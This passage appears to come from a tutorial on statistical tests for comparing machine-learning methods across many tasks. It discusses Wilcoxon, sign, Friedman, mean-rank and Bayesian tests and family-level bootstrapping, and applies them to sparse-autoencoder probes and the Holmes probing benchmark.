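A z below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Demšar's example compares a decision tree with and without a tuned setting on 14 datasets. The tuned version has the higher AUC on ten datasets, the untuned version on two, and two are tied. The rank sums are 93 and 12. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant if the smaller rank sum is 21 or less, so the tuned version is significantly better.

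In the example of A and B, A's eight small wins share ranks 1 to 8 and its two large losses share ranks 9 and 10, so the rank sums are 36 for A and 19 for B. None of the three tests gives a significant result with ten tasks. The last column shows the results for a hypothetical 50 tasks in the same proportions, with 40 small wins and ten large losses. The Wilcoxon p-values use the normal approximation.

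| Test | 10 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| paired t-test | favours B, p = 0.32 | favours B, p = 0.02 |
| sign test | favours A, p = 0.11 | favours A, p < 0.001 |
| Wilcoxon | favours A, p = 0.39 | favours A, p = 0.08 |

With 50 tasks, B is significantly better by the t-test and A is significantly better by the sign test. These results are compatible because B has the higher average and A wins more often. Demšar makes the general point that researchers should choose a test partly by what they want to measure.

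The Wilcoxon test is not a neutral compromise here, because it assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed. Many small wins with a few large losses are probably about as asymmetric as probe results get. The test also converts a loss of 0.08 to a rank, so the loss would count no more if it were 0.3.

### Testing a marginal gain with many zeros

The marginal gain gives these tests few tasks to work with, because adding SAE probes left the choice unchanged on 99 of the 113 tasks, where the gain was exactly zero. A sign test drops these zeros and, with the remaining 14 tasks, needs at least 12 to have the same sign for p to be below 0.05. If an SAE probe were truly worse than the baseline on 70% of the tasks where it is chosen, at least 12 of the 14 would be losses only 16% of the time.

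Demšar's version of the Wilcoxon test keeps the zeros and splits their ranks evenly between the two sides, leaving one out if their number is odd. His example has only two zeros, so this makes little difference there. With 99 zeros, the test becomes far too conservative, because the formula's standard deviation assumes that every rank could fall on either side, while the zeros' ranks are always split evenly. Even if all 14 non-zero differences were losses, z would be only −2.1, and if just one of them were a small gain, the result would not be significant.

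When the decision is whether to add a method, the average should include the tasks with zero gain, because adding the method changed nothing on them. A confidence interval for the mean marginal gain over all 113 tasks is therefore more useful than a sign test. Kantamneni and colleagues plot 95% intervals of this kind for the data-scarcity and class-imbalance conditions.

### Ranking more than two methods

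When a study compares several methods, researchers often rank them on each task and average the ranks. The Friedman test then checks whether the methods differ at all. For m methods and n tasks, with R_i the sum of method i's ranks,

S = 12 / (n m (m+1)) × Σ [R_i − n(m+1)/2]²

If the methods are equally good, S follows a chi-squared distribution with m−1 degrees of freedom. A large S shows that some methods differ, but not which. To find out, many researchers compare the mean ranks R̄ of each pair:

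z = |R̄_A − R̄_B| / √(m(m+1)/(6n))

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object to this second step because its result for A and B depends on which other methods are in the study. They construct an example in which A has 80% accuracy on ten datasets and 50% on another ten, and B has the reverse. When only these two are compared, the p-value is 1. When three more methods are added, the mean ranks become 4 for A and 2.5 for B, and the difference becomes significant, even though the accuracies of A and B have not changed.

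The other methods in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two methods. In a simulation with 20 datasets, the sign test detected B's advantage over A 94% of the time. When three much better methods were added, the mean-rank test detected it only 4.6% of the time, because the additions raised the gap in rank that the test requires without changing the gap between A and B.

This happens with real classifiers too. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 datasets, including two versions of naive Bayes. They tested the difference between those two versions ten times, each time including a different pair of the other five classifiers. The difference was significant in seven of the ten tests. A Wilcoxon test uses only the results of the two versions, so its p-value is 0.0002 whichever other classifiers are in the study.

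One of their cases is especially relevant to SAE probes, which usually come in several variants. Suppose a researcher enters A together with four weaker variants of it. Where A beats B, the variants all fall between them, so A ranks first and B sixth. Where B wins, B ranks first and A second. In the ten-task example, this widens the gap in mean rank from 0.6 to 3.8:

| | A's mean rank | B's mean rank |
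|---|---|---|
| A and B alone, A wins 8 of 10 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| with four weaker variants of A, A wins 8 of 10 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| with four weaker variants of A, A wins 2 of 10 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In the last row, A still has the better mean rank, although B beats it on eight of the ten tasks. Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair with a sign or Wilcoxon test instead, because these tests use only the results of the two methods being compared. The researcher still has to correct for the number of pairs.

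### Ranking models over 208 probing datasets

The largest use of ranks in probing is *Holmes*, a benchmark of what language models know about grammar and meaning. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues trained linear probes on the last layer of 59 language models, using 208 datasets and five seeds for each. They scored classification datasets by macro F1 (a score that combines precision and recall, averaged over classes) and used correlation for those where the probe predicts a number. Averaging F1 scores with correlations would make little sense, which is a good reason to use ranks.

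Their main summary is the mean winning rate, which is how often a model beats the others, averaged over the datasets. If there are no ties, this is just the mean rank on a different scale:

mean winning rate = (m − mean rank) / (m − 1)

With 59 models, a mean rank of 1 gives 100% and a mean rank of 59 gives 0%. The objections to mean ranks therefore also apply here. Adding several close relatives of one model can change the order of two other models. This matters for *Holmes* because many of its 59 models are different sizes from the same families.

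The winning rates also leave out the size of the differences. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders (which read a text in both directions) had a mean winning rate of 52%, against 21% for decoders (which read only from left to right). Encoders usually scored higher, but the gap in probe scores could be large or small. Scores varied between seeds with an average standard deviation of 0.02. With so many models, some neighbours in the ranking may differ by less than that, and noise would then determine which one wins.

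A single ranking hides differences between kinds of task. FLAN-UL2 ranks first overall, but other models lead on particular types of phenomena. Waldis and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the rankings for their five types agree. The average between types was 0.55, but only 0.44 for discourse, such as how sentences in a text relate. Training a model to follow instructions raised the winning rate by 10% on average for word structure but lowered it by 3% for word meaning, so the overall average change of 2% doesn't reflect the effect on either type.

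The benchmark also probes only the last layer. Wu and Wei found that the best layer came well before the end of the network in the models they compared, so a model could rank low on *Holmes* because the information is harder for a probe to extract from its last layer than from an earlier one.

### Differences too small to matter

With enough tasks, a significance test can detect a difference too small to matter. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) simulated pairs of classifiers that were practically equivalent but not exactly equal.

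With 50 datasets, the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in about 25% of the simulations, and this share rises with more datasets. With the hierarchical model in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, one can instead conclude that two classifiers are equivalent. The model is more conservative than the Wilcoxon test, so it may also miss more real differences.

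*Time for a change* (2016) explains a simpler Bayesian method, a version of the signed-rank test. The researcher first decides which differences are too small to matter, for example anything within 0.01 in either direction. The test then gives the probabilities that A is better, that B is better, and that the two are practically equivalent. To get them, it repeatedly draws random weights for the tasks, averages the differences for every pair of tasks, and adds up the weight of the pairs whose average falls in each outcome's range. An outcome's probability is the share of draws in which it has the most weight. The calculation takes less than a second for 150,000 draws.

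For the ten-task example, with a margin of 0.01, the probability of practical equivalence is about 0.82 and the probability that B is better is about 0.18. A has almost no chance of being better, because its wins of 0.005 are all inside the margin. With a margin of 0.004, those wins count, and A becomes the most probable winner. The researcher should therefore fix the margin before seeing the results, ideally based on what a gain in AUC is worth in practice. Like the ordinary Wilcoxon test, this test limits the influence of large losses, so someone who has to bear those losses still needs the mean difference.

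### Resampling families of tasks

All of these tests treat tasks as independent, which related tasks are not. A bootstrap over families of tasks avoids this assumption and works with any of the summaries above, including the mean marginal gain:

1. Sort the tasks into families that share a source or a kind of question.
2. Draw as many families as there are, at random and with replacement, keeping all the tasks in each family drawn.
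3. Compute the summary on the resulting set of tasks.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose the ten tasks of the example form five families of two, with both large losses in the same family. If we resample single tasks, A has the higher average in 11% of the resamples, the ones that include neither losing task. If we resample families, the figure rises to 33%, because leaving out one family removes both losses. Five families are too few for a reliable interval, but the comparison shows how much more certain a result can look when related tasks are counted separately.

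The 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled come from 27 sources, two of which supply 53 of the tasks. In the extreme case where a method had the same true advantage on every task from a given source, the average over all 113 tasks would be only about as precise as an average over eight independent tasks. Weighting each source equally would raise that equivalent number to 27, but it would also change what the average measures, since a source with one task would count as much as a source with 30.

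Repeating a comparison under many conditions doesn't add independent tasks. The 20 training sizes and 19 class ratios all reuse the same collection, so 39 results without a meaningful gain are much weaker evidence than 39 separate studies would be. Similarly, David and Fomin found that an added instruction helped in 110 of 120 combinations of probe, model, layer and instruction, but these combinations share datasets. A sign test that treated them as independent would be highly significant. A researcher who wants to generalise to new data should instead resample the datasets, keeping all the combinations for each one together.
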